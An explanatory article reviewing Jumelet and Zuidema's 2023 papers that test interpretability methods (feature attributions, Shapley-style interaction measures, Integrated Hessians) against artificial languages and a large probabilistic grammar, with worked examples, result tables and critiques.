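# Jumelet and Zuidema's 2023 papers on checking interpretability methods against known grammars

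## Why a test of an explanation needs a known answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A typical method takes one output, such as the verdict that a film review is positive, and scores each word of the review by how much it contributed. Different methods often give different scores, and the network is too complicated for researchers to tell which are right by inspecting it. In two 2023 papers, Jumelet and Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam address this problem by building cases where they know the answer beforehand.

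In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks on artificial languages with a handful of rules and compared how well a range of explanation methods recovered those rules. Later that year, in *Transparency at the Source*, they trained language models (networks that predict words in text) on sentences from a far larger artificial grammar, whose probabilities they could compute exactly. Jaap Jumelet was then a doctoral student at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, and Willem Zuidema was his supervisor. Both papers became chapters of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), in which he writes that he led both studies and Zuidema supervised them.

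### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing and wrong. Jumelet and Zuidema use two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) to separate these properties. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights would coincide with the correct outputs, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached those outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a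 defendant will reoffend together with the supposed reasons for it.

Asking people to grade explanations therefore measures the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanation would not need one. They also reject answer keys from human annotators, because these record what the model should attend to, and a model that makes mistakes may attend to something else. They want faithfulness measured on a scale, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

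Suppose a researcher uses an interpretability method to check whether a language model has learned some rule of English grammar, and finds no trace of the rule. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema list three possible reasons: the model may not have learned the rule, the method may have missed it, or the researcher may have been wrong to assume that fluent English requires it. If the model was trained on ordinary text, the researcher can't be sure which reason is correct, because nobody has the rules that produced the text.

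When researchers generate the training text from a grammar, they can check whether a rule is in the grammar, so they know whether there was a rule for the method to find. They can also test, to a fair degree, whether the model learned the rule by comparing its predictions with the grammar's own probabilities. If the predictions match and the method still finds nothing, there is reason to suspect the method.

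### Two words that matter only together

The word scores in the film review example are *feature attributions*. A feature here is a single input item, such as a word, and a feature attribution method splits the model's output into contributions from each feature. In Jumelet's example sentence about keys and a cabinet, the subject "keys" raises the model's score for the verb, and the intervening "cabinet" lowers it.

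Some outputs do not split up that way. For example, a toy spam filter might output 1 if a message contains both "free" and "prize", as in "free prize today", and 0 otherwise. If a message has neither word, adding just one of them leaves the output at 0, but adding both raises it to 1. The *feature interaction* is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which here is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

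A second filter adds half a point for each of the two words, so it also outputs 1 on this message. An attribution method that shares credit evenly will assign one half to "free" and one half to "prize" with either filter, so its scores don't show that the filters follow different rules. The interaction is 1 for the first filter and 1 − (½ + ½) = 0 for the second, so it does distinguish them.

Grammar is full of cases like the first filter. Whether a closing bracket is right depends on which bracket it closes, and a singular verb is wrong only if its subject is plural. This is why Jumelet and Zuidema test *interaction methods*, which score pairs or groups of input items, where most earlier work had tested attributions. They also consider interaction methods harder to check, and few people had tried them on language.

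### Testing by removal

The usual way of testing an attribution is to tamper with the input. If an explanation names the words that mattered, deleting those words should change the output. DeYoung and colleagues made two measures out of this idea in 2020. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer on input x, and R for the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

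- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A high value is good, because it means the model needed these words.
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A low value is good, because it means these words were enough.

On the first spam filter, with its output used as the probability, an explanation that highlights only "free" gets a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0 = 1, the best possible, and a sufficiency of 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible. An explanation that highlights both words gets 1 and 0, perfect on each. So comprehensiveness cannot distinguish half of the pair from the whole pair. Both measures are working as designed here, since "free" is necessary but not enough. But tests of this family tend to rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently, and this assumption is false where words interact.

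The disagreement extends beyond toy examples. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace this to the faithfulness requirement itself. Highlighting a set of words does not specify whether the words are necessary or sufficient, and until somebody decides which, there is no definite claim to check. They advise picking the measure that fits the use, which is sensible for a bank that must give reasons for refusing a loan but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method works in general. There was no agreed test for faithfulness when Jumelet and Zuidema wrote, and there still isn't one. Sun (2026), in the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding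 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

Deletion also damages the sentence. In Jumelet's example, removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", which is unlike the text the model trained on. The model's output may then change because the string is odd, regardless of how important "is" was. One can fill the gap with a neutral substitute, known as a *baseline*, but the results then depend a good deal on the substitute. For image classifiers, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice heavily affects which attribution methods perform best. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues instead removed the supposedly important items from the training data, retrained the model, and measured how much its performance fell. The retrained model has learned from data with gaps, but it is no longer the model that the explanation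 was about.

A more pointed criticism is that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can miss bias in an attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) trained the language model BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, to sort random strings of 20 tokens into two classes, with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and performed at chance. An unbiased attribution method should then pick each position in the string about equally often as the most important one. The simplest of the six methods tested scores a token by how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in it. With BERT on strings of shuffled punctuation marks, its choices were 0.44 away from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the other five. Yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency were at or near zero for all six methods, so the most biased method could not be identified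 from either measure.

This result is limited evidence because Kamp and colleagues report the two measures only for models that have learned nothing from their input, and such models give flat readings whatever one deletes. Still, a sufficiency near zero ordinarily counts as a good score, and here a badly biased method got one. A reader could interpret that score correctly only by already knowing that the model had learned nothing.

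### Black, grey and glass boxes

We don't have that kind of prior knowledge about an ordinary trained network, a *black box*. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish two alternatives. A *glass box* is a model built by hand whose behaviour is fully understood. A *grey box* is a model trained normally, but on data designed so that we can be fairly confident which cues it relies on, even though we don't know how it works inside.

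Planting shortcuts in a model's training data makes the model a grey box. Bastings and colleagues and, separately, Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022. If the model comes to rely on a planted shortcut, a faithful attribution method should highlight it.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) is an example of the glass box ("white box" is Hao's term). Hao set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand, and each solved its task perfectly. An LSTM is a network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. In the string aacb, each a forms the pair ab with the b, so a good attribution should mark both a's and the b, but not the c.

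All five attribution methods that Hao tried made errors. Occlusion, which blanks out one symbol at a time and records the change in output, gave both a's in aacb a score of zero on one network, because when either a is removed, the other still forms a pair with the b. Here again the symbols act jointly, and changing them one at a time doesn't reveal their joint effect.

Hao built two networks for this task. One counts symbols and pairs, while the other steps through the states of a small automaton. The networks classify every string the same way, but their attributions looked radically different. Hao measured the difference with a test that repeatedly deletes the highest-scoring symbol and recomputes the scores until no qualifying pair is left. The best possible choices delete 42.7% of the string on average, and random choices delete 96.1%. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the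 output's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one, deleted 47.5% on the counting network and 94.9% on the automaton network, where it was barely better than chance.

Hao's two networks agree on every string but work quite differently. This is a problem for an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many faithfulness tests, that two models with the same predictions must share the same reasoning, so a faithful method has to explain them alike. Even complete knowledge of a network does not settle what the right attribution looks like. One of the five methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, left the first letter of each pair unmarked on the counting network, and Hao counts this as a failure. But Hao also explains that the first letter does not raise the counters that decide the output. On that view, the method described the network's mechanism reasonably well,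 even though it described the rule poorly.

Nobody can build anything like a modern language model by hand, and hand-set weights may not resemble those that training produces. Jumelet and Zuidema instead use grey boxes. In the first paper, they trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no errors on either the training strings or a separate test set. They argue that a network can get a perfect score only by using the rules of the language.

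That argument matters because Jumelet and Zuidema use the grammar as an answer key, and Jacovi and Goldberg objected that answer keys record what a model should do rather than what it does. The key is legitimate only to the extent that the network follows the grammar. Perfect accuracy is good evidence that the network gives the answers the rules require, but weaker evidence about how it gets them, as Hao's pair of networks shows. Success on these small networks may also not carry over to large models of natural language, a gap that Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem.

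### A grammar with probabilities

In both papers the known answers come from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, or PCFG, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each. Here is one with five rules, where S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1.0 |
| NP → dogs | 0.6 |
| NP → cats | 0.4 |
| VP → bark | 0.7 |
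| VP → meow | 0.3 |

To generate a sentence, start with S and keep replacing symbols, choosing among the rules for each symbol according to their probabilities, until only words remain. The probability of the result is the product of the probabilities of the rules used along the way. For "dogs bark" that is

1.0 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The other three sentences have probabilities of 0.18 ("dogs meow"), 0.28 ("cats bark") and 0.12 ("cats meow"), and the four add up to 1. A larger grammar can sometimes produce the same sentence by several routes, and the sentence's probability is then the sum of the routes' probabilities.

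The grammar also determines the best possible prediction at each point, which nobody knows for real English. After "dogs", for example, the next word is "bark" with probability 0.7, so a language model trained on text from this grammar can do no better than to give "bark" that probability.

"Context-free" means that the choice of rule for one symbol doesn't depend on how the other symbols are expanded. The choice of verb therefore doesn't depend on the noun, and in this language cats bark more often than they meow. Jumelet and Zuidema use dogs and cats to make the same point about simple PCFGs, and it is one reason the second paper needs a much larger grammar with finer categories. This oddity doesn't matter for testing an explanation. A model that has learned the toy language well gives "bark" a higher probability than "meow" after "cats", so an explanation that showed it favoring "meow"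 would be plausible but unfaithful.

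## Testing interaction measures on small artificial languages

Designing an interaction method requires choosing a baseline, which replaces the symbols that the method removes, and a measure, which turns the resulting changes in output into a score. Jumelet and Zuidema treat these choices as independent, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee had done for attribution methods in 2021. This let them test combinations of baselines and measures that nobody had tried before, and check how much each choice matters.

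### What to put in the gap

Let f be the network's output and S the set of positions whose symbols stay in the string. Then

v(S) = f(symbols in S from the input, all others from the baseline).

The hand calculations below assume a perfect network, with f = 1 for a well-formed string and f = 0 for any other.

The simplest baselines are fixed. One replaces the list of numbers that a network uses to represent a symbol with a list of zeros, although no symbol in the training data is represented that way. Another replaces each symbol with a particular other symbol, such as every round bracket with a square one.

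The other baselines are random draws. For an *expected* baseline, the method draws a whole string, either well-formed or corrupted, computes a score with it, and averages the scores over many draws. An *interventional* baseline ignores the symbols that stay. Jumelet and Zuidema drew these replacements from the overall frequencies of the symbols, from their frequencies at each position, or as a block from a training string. An *observational* baseline draws only replacements that occur together with the symbols that stay. If x_S stands for the symbols that stay and x′ for the replacements, the last two are

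- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′)]
- observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′) | x_S]

Conditioning on x_S keeps the strings realistic, but it can make a symbol seem important when it has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a language has only two strings, "()" and "[]", equally common, and a network outputs 1 if the first bracket is round and 0 otherwise, so the second bracket has no effect. If we keep only the second bracket of "()", the conditional baseline always fills in a round first bracket, and the output is 1. An independent baseline does so half the time, for an average output of ½. The second bracket therefore appears to matter under the conditional baseline. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out more generally that the Shapley-Taylor index, one of the measures below, loses its guarantee about irrelevant features under conditional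 baselines. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 that conditioning is wrong because removing a feature should break its connection with the rest.

### How to score a pair

Most of the measures build on the second difference, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write as

δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T),

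where T is a set of other positions that stay. If i and j contribute separately, adding j has the same effect whether or not i is there, and the result is zero.

The identity-rule language shows how this works. Its strings begin with two identical symbols, and anything may follow. Take the input aabcb and the well-formed baseline bbaca. Keeping both of the first two symbols gives aa at the front, which is fine. Keeping only one gives ab or ba, which breaks the rule, and keeping neither gives bb, which is fine again. So

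v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

For the first and third symbols, the sum is v(13) − v(1) − v(3) + v(none) = 0 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. It is also 0 for every other pair that includes an irrelevant symbol. If the baseline begins with aa as well, the sum is 0 even for the true pair, which is one reason to average over several baselines.

The *Shapley interaction index* (SII) and the *Shapley-Taylor interaction index* (STII) average the second difference over every possible T. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. With n symbols in the string and t of them in T,

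- SII(i,j) = Σ_T [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · δ_ij(T)
- STII(i,j) = (2/n) Σ_T δ_ij(T) / C(n − 1, t)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. SII gives each size of T the same total weight, while STII favors small sets. STII's scores for single symbols and pairs add up to v(all) − v(none). SII's need not, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that it can exaggerate interactions or give them what looks like the wrong sign. Both are expensive. A string of 20 symbols has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets T for each pair.

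Two cheaper measures use just two outputs per score:

- Group Ablation(i,j) = v(all) − v(all except i and j)
- Archipelago(I) = v(I only) − v(none)

Archipelago, introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), has two steps. A detector first squares the second difference for each pair, averages the squares over two contexts (the rest of the input intact, and the rest replaced), and merges overlapping pairs into sets. The formula above then scores each set I. Tsang and colleagues separated the steps because an interaction can be positive when the score they wanted is negative. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" together may lower the predicted sentiment by less than the sum of their separate effects, which makes their interaction positive, but Tsang and colleagues wanted the pair's score to be negative because both words count against the film.

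The remaining measures use calculus. The *Hessian* score is the squared second derivative (∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j)², which measures how a tiny change in one symbol's numbers alters the effect of a tiny change in the other's. A variant multiplies the derivative by the input. Both can vanish when the output is flat around the input, which is common in a confident network. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, give the example of a network that outputs a high value if exactly one of two switches is on. The output is level at all four settings, so the Hessian is zero at each. Their remedy, *Integrated Hessians* (IH), adds up second derivatives on the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

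IH(i,j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ.

This does detect the interaction between the switches. On simulated data with continuous features, Janizek and colleagues found that it identified the strongest interactions better than every other method they tested, except an approximation of SII that took much longer to compute.

### The experiment

Jumelet and Zuidema tested these measures on three languages. In the palindromes, capitals mark the second half.

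| Language | Grammar | Example | Number of strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | S → x x A; A → x A or nothing | aabcb | 1,000 |
| Dyck-2 (nested brackets) | S → (S), [S], SS or nothing | [()] | 15,000 |
| Palindromes | S → x S X or nothing | abBA | 5,000 |

Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted well-formed strings as little as possible. For the identity rule, they changed one of the first two symbols, and for Dyck-2 they replaced one bracket with any other. The networks had one layer with 20 hidden units and reached 100% accuracy, even on the fifth of the strings held out for testing. The published scores are for LSTMs, but small Transformers gave similar results.

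Each method then produces a table of scores for all pairs of positions in a string. *Average Relative Rank* (ARR) measures how high the true partners come in it. For each position, rank the scores in its row from 0 (lowest) to n − 1 (highest), take the partner's rank, and divide by n − 1. ARR is the average of these numbers. Here are some invented scores for [()], with partners in bold:

| | [ | ( | ) | ] | Partner's rank ÷ 3 |
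|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 1 |
| ( | 0.2 | 0 | **0.3** | 0.4 | ⅔ |
| ) | 0.1 | **0.3** | 0 | 0.5 | ⅔ |
| ] | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The ARR is (1 + ⅔ + ⅔ + 1)/4 ≈ 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5. Because ARR ranks signed scores, reversing every sign turns an ARR of 0.24 into 0.76, so a value far below 0.5 may mean that a method detects the structure but gives its scores the wrong sign.

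### The identity rule

ARR on the identity rule:

| Baseline | Group Ablation | SII | STII | IH | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, gets 0.93, better than any method with the zero baseline. Its variant gets 0.66.

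The two Shapley indices get perfect scores with either kind of sampled string, as the hand calculation suggests. With a corrupted baseline, the second difference for the true pair is 1 or 0 instead of 2 or 0, so its average is still higher than the zeros for the other pairs.

Group Ablation's 1.00 is harder to reconcile with its formula. With a well-formed baseline, replacing both of the first two symbols leaves a well-formed string, so the true pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. Replacing one of them along with an irrelevant symbol usually breaks the rule and scores 1 − 0 = 1. The printed formula therefore ranks the true pair lowest in its row, giving an ARR near 0. Jumelet repeats both the formula and the scores in his thesis. Most likely the ranking used the opposite sign, which would produce the 1.00. But that wouldn't explain the 0.53 reported for corrupted baselines, where the printed sign should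 give an ARR near 1 and the reversed sign an ARR near 0.

Archipelago's results have a simpler explanation. The true pair scores 1 − 1 = 0 with a well-formed baseline and 1 − 0 = 1 with a corrupted one. With the well-formed baseline, the detection step finds the pair easily (its second difference is 2), but the scoring step then doesn't distinguish it from pairs that don't interact. ARR tests the scoring step, so it is somewhat unfair to Archipelago, which is designed to find interactions in the detection step.

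### Brackets and palindromes

ARR on Dyck-2:

| Baseline | Group Ablation | SII | STII | IH | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.466 |
| Swapped bracket types | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.837 | 0.528 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.723 | 0.250 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.665 | 0.554 |
| Symbol frequencies | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.881 | – | – |
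| Frequencies by position | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.906 | – | – |
| Block from a training string | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.952 | – | – |
| Conditional | 0.956 | 0.989 | 0.991 | – | – |

The baseline matters more here than the choice between Group Ablation and the Shapley indices. SII rises from 0.555, little better than chance, to a perfect score when the baseline swaps square and round brackets. Integrated Hessians scores at most 0.837, which means the matching bracket ranks about three places below the top in a string of 20 brackets. The plain Hessian scores 0.413 and its variant 0.542.

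Swapping bracket types suits this task because it doesn't change any bracket's direction, so the same brackets remain partners. If both members of a pair change type, the string is still well-formed. For example, [()] becomes (()) when the outer pair changes. If two brackets that aren't partners change, two pairs break. Over all sets T for [()], SII and STII both equal 4/3 for each true pair and 1/3 for every other pair. This doesn't help Archipelago, because keeping one true pair and swapping everything else also leaves a well-formed string, and the score is again 1 − 1 = 0.

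Jumelet and Zuidema call the perfect scores encouraging but point out that the swap depends heavily on the nature of brackets, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for English. The conditional baseline doesn't require this swap and scores almost as well, at 0.989 for SII, but the distribution it needs is hard to obtain for a more complex language.

ARR on palindromes:

| Baseline | Group Ablation | SII | STII | IH | Archipelago |
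|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.450 | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.505 | 0.356 |
| Fixed mapping to other letters | 0.980 | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.439 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.943 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.535 | 0.717 |
| Symbol frequencies | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.760 | – | – |
| Frequencies by position | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.792 | – | – |
| Block from a training string | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
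| Conditional | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.999 | – | – |

Well-formed strings are an almost perfect baseline for palindromes but not for brackets. This is probably because all palindromes of a given length link the same positions (first with last, second with second-last), whereas two bracket strings usually link different ones. The identity rule also links the same two positions in every string. A good baseline for these measures therefore seems to be a different well-formed string with the same links as the input. This doesn't explain why the fixed mapping falls short on palindromes, since it also preserves the links.

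Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that methods such as Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. This is fair for brackets and palindromes, where neither method scores above 0.837 with any baseline, but too strong for the identity rule, where each method reaches 1.00 with one baseline.

### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rule?

All of these scores use the grammar as the ground truth, on the argument that a network can reach 100% accuracy only by following it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of argument in *AttributionLab*, because training doesn't guarantee that a network uses all of the designed features and only those. They trained an image classifier on pictures with relevant objects in the center and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy while ignoring those in the center. They therefore set their networks'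 weights by hand, as Hao had done for networks that process strings.

Their example works because the picture contains the answer twice. Minimal corruption largely rules out that kind of redundancy. Changing either of the first two symbols in an identity-rule string can change the right answer, so a network that ignored one of them would make mistakes. The same goes for every bracket in Dyck-2. But a network can respond to every bracket without tracking which ones are paired. Flipping a single bracket always upsets the counts, so a network could get every string in the training and test sets right by checking only that it has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". This network would also accept ([)], but no single flip produces such a string, so neither set would expose the error. Jumelet and Zuidema's claim that perfect accuracy requires the grammatical rules is therefore false for Dyck-2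 as they set it up.

Networks do learn such shortcuts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers on strings with one type of bracket, leaving out all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. Every network scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of string. On the omitted kind, some rejected the strings because of the nesting, while others accepted them because of the equal counts. A few classified them by whether the first bracket was an opening one, though they can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the bad ones. None of the one-layer networks learned nesting. This is a concern for Jumelet and Zuidema's one-layer Transformers, but less so for their LSTMs, because Li and colleagues found that recurrent networks (the family that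 includes LSTMs) tend to learn hierarchical rules.

The ARR scores are evidence that the LSTM wasn't merely counting. In a string with two bracket pairs, a counting network would treat both closing brackets alike, so the first opening bracket would interact equally with each. No method could then rank true partners first every time. Group Ablation and SII did rank them first every time with swapped bracket types, which would be very hard to explain if the network had no record of which brackets belong together.

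In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticize the practice of explaining a network by inspecting one component at a time. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next bracket in Dyck strings. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) varied widely and usually didn't look like a record of open brackets. Wen and colleagues also proved that such a network can predict optimally even when its second layer attends equally to everything. Jumelet and Zuidema can reply that their approach treats the network as a black box. Group Ablation, Archipelago and the Shapley indices use only inputs and outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs for every string get identical scores, whatever their attention patterns. Integrated Hessians and the plain Hessian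 are exceptions because they need derivatives.

That reply works only if the networks agree on the strings that the methods use, and perfect accuracy does not ensure this. It nearly ensures it for the identity rule, because any mixture of two strings is either well-formed or has two different symbols at the front, like the corrupted strings in training. But mixtures of bracket strings can contain many errors at once, while the training strings had at most one, and the zero baseline adds symbols that never appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues built this problem into one of their handmade networks, which behaves unpredictably on colors outside its design, and found that the usual removal tests became unreliable.

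The conditional baseline avoids unfamiliar strings. In its strict form, it fills the gaps so that every result is a string from the corpus, and a perfect network outputs the correct label for each. (The corpus must include corrupted strings; otherwise every output would be 1 and every interaction 0.) Any two perfect networks therefore get the same scores, even if one counts and the other tracks partners. A high ARR with this baseline shows that the method can recover the structure of the language, but it gives little information about the individual network.

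The swapped-bracket results avoid this problem and also help explain the low scores. SII's 1.000 shows that the LSTM's outputs on these half-swapped strings contained the bracket structure. Archipelago had access to the same outputs and scored 0.528, so its low score comes from its scoring rule, not from the network. Integrated Hessians' 0.837 is harder to interpret because the method follows the network through blends of "(" and "[" that are not symbols. Accuracy on real strings doesn't constrain what the network does with these blends, so the score could reflect either a failure of the method or odd behaviour by the network.

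## Training language models on a grammar with known probabilities

Perfect accuracy was evidence that a network had learned the rules of the small languages. A language model can't reach perfect accuracy, because the next word is partly random. In the second paper, Jumelet and Zuidema therefore measured how closely several language models matched the large grammar's probabilities.

### Building the grammar

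In the five-rule grammar of dogs and cats, the verb doesn't depend on the noun. Splitting the NP and VP categories in two adds this dependence. Suppose NP-1 produces "dogs", NP-2 "cats", VP-1 "bark" and VP-2 "meow", and S becomes NP-1 VP-1 with probability 0.6 and NP-2 VP-2 with probability 0.4. Then "bark" always follows "dogs" and "meow" always follows "cats", although the grammar is still context-free.

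Petrov and colleagues automated this kind of splitting in 2006 for the Berkeley Parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Their procedure starts from a treebank (a collection of sentences with their grammatical trees) and splits the categories into subcategories. It then merges back any split that does little to raise the probability of the treebank, and repeats both steps. Without the merging, the grammar would become so specialized that it fitted only the sentences it came from.

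Jumelet and Zuidema ran five cycles on 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books. That was the largest sample their 32 GB of memory could handle. The finished grammar had 718 categories, up from 96, and 54,497 distinct tokens (words and punctuation marks). About 2.2 million of its 2.5 million rules turn a category into a token. Parser errors make the grammar a worse description of English, but it still works as an answer key because it is correct by definition about the sentences it generates.

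Jumelet and Zuidema sampled 7.5 million training sentences, or 97 million tokens, from this grammar, along with smaller test sets. They kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens. They allowed duplicates within a set, since common sentences should recur, but no sentence appears in more than one set.

### The best possible score

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probability P,

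PPL = P^(−1/n) = exp(−(ln P)/n).

A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. Jumelet and Zuidema print the formula without the minus sign, which would make every perplexity less than 1, but their reported values are all above 40, so they must have used the usual definition.

The original dogs-and-cats grammar shows why the true source sets a lower bound. If a model uses the grammar's own probabilities, its perplexity over many sentences is 1.90. A model that gives each noun and each verb a probability of ½ scores 2.00, and no model can score below 1.90 on average. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, write the general relation as

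expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q),

where the loss is the negative log probability that the model Q gives to a sentence from the source P. The entropy H(P) is the unpredictability of the source itself, which no model can remove. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. With ordinary English nobody knows H(P), so a perplexity of 70 could be nearly perfect or quite poor.

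### Getting the probabilities out of the grammar

A *causal* language model predicts each word from the words before it. The grammar's own prediction is a ratio of two prefix probabilities:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = P(sentence begins w₁ … wᵢ) / P(sentence begins w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

In the original toy grammar, sentences that begin with "dogs" have a total probability of 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, and those that begin with "dogs bark" have 0.42, so the probability of "bark" after "dogs" is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. A large grammar has too many continuations to list, but Stolcke's 1995 algorithm computes the totals without listing them.

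A *masked* language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Jumelet and Zuidema derived a formula for this case. Here, w is the hidden word, "rest" is the other words, and c is a possible category of w.

1. The hidden word has one category directly above it in the tree, so we can sum over the possibilities: P(w | rest) = Σ_c P(w | c, rest) · P(c | rest).
2. The grammar is context-free, so once we know the category, the other words tell us nothing more about w. This leaves P(w | c), which is called the *inside probability* β_c(w).
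3. The *outside probability* α_c is the joint probability of the other words and category c in the gap. Adding up α over all categories gives P(rest), so P(c | rest) = α_c / Σ_k α_k.

Together these give

P(w | rest) = Σ_c β_c(w) · α_c / Σ_k α_k.

Suppose the outside probabilities for a gap are 0.03 for a noun and 0.01 for a verb. The context then makes a noun three times as likely as a verb, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If "bark" has a probability of 0.02 among nouns and 0.10 among verbs, its probability in the gap is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.04.

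The inside-outside algorithm (1979) computes these quantities efficiently. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) found a similar formula at the same time and proved that no method can predict masked words in PCFG-generated sentences better than this algorithm.

Multiplying a masked model's word probabilities doesn't give the probability of the sentence, so masked models are scored by *pseudo-perplexity*, which puts the average log probability of the masked words into the usual perplexity formula. Pseudo-perplexity is much lower than ordinary perplexity because context on both sides makes the words easier to predict. Masked and left-to-right models can therefore be compared only by how close each comes to its own bound.

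### How close the models came

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small versions of five well-known Transformers, each with eight layers and 9.5 to 15.6 million parameters, for one pass through the corpus. They excluded tokens that occurred fewer than five times from both the models' vocabulary and the scores.

| Model | Type | Perplexity | Bound | Ratio | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
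| BERT | masked | 71.9 | 63.9 | 1.13 | 92.7% | 0.969 |
| RoBERTa | masked | 71.8 | 63.9 | 1.12 | 92.7% | 0.969 |
| DeBERTa | masked | 71.1 | 63.9 | 1.11 | 93.0% | 0.970 |
| GPT-2 | causal | 192.8 | 183.1 | 1.05 | 97.0% | 0.984 |
| OPT | causal | 194.2 | 183.1 | 1.06 | 96.7% | 0.983 |

A ratio of 1.05 means that GPT-2 assigned the actual next word, on a geometric average over words, about 95% of the probability that the grammar assigned it. For DeBERTa the figure is about 90%.

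The last two columns compare the model's log probabilities with the grammar's, word by word. R² is the share of the variation in the grammar's values that the model's values predict. A high correlation is easier to achieve than a ratio close to 1. A model that gave every word half its true probability would have a perfect correlation but a ratio of 2, and differences in how common words are can account for much of a high correlation.

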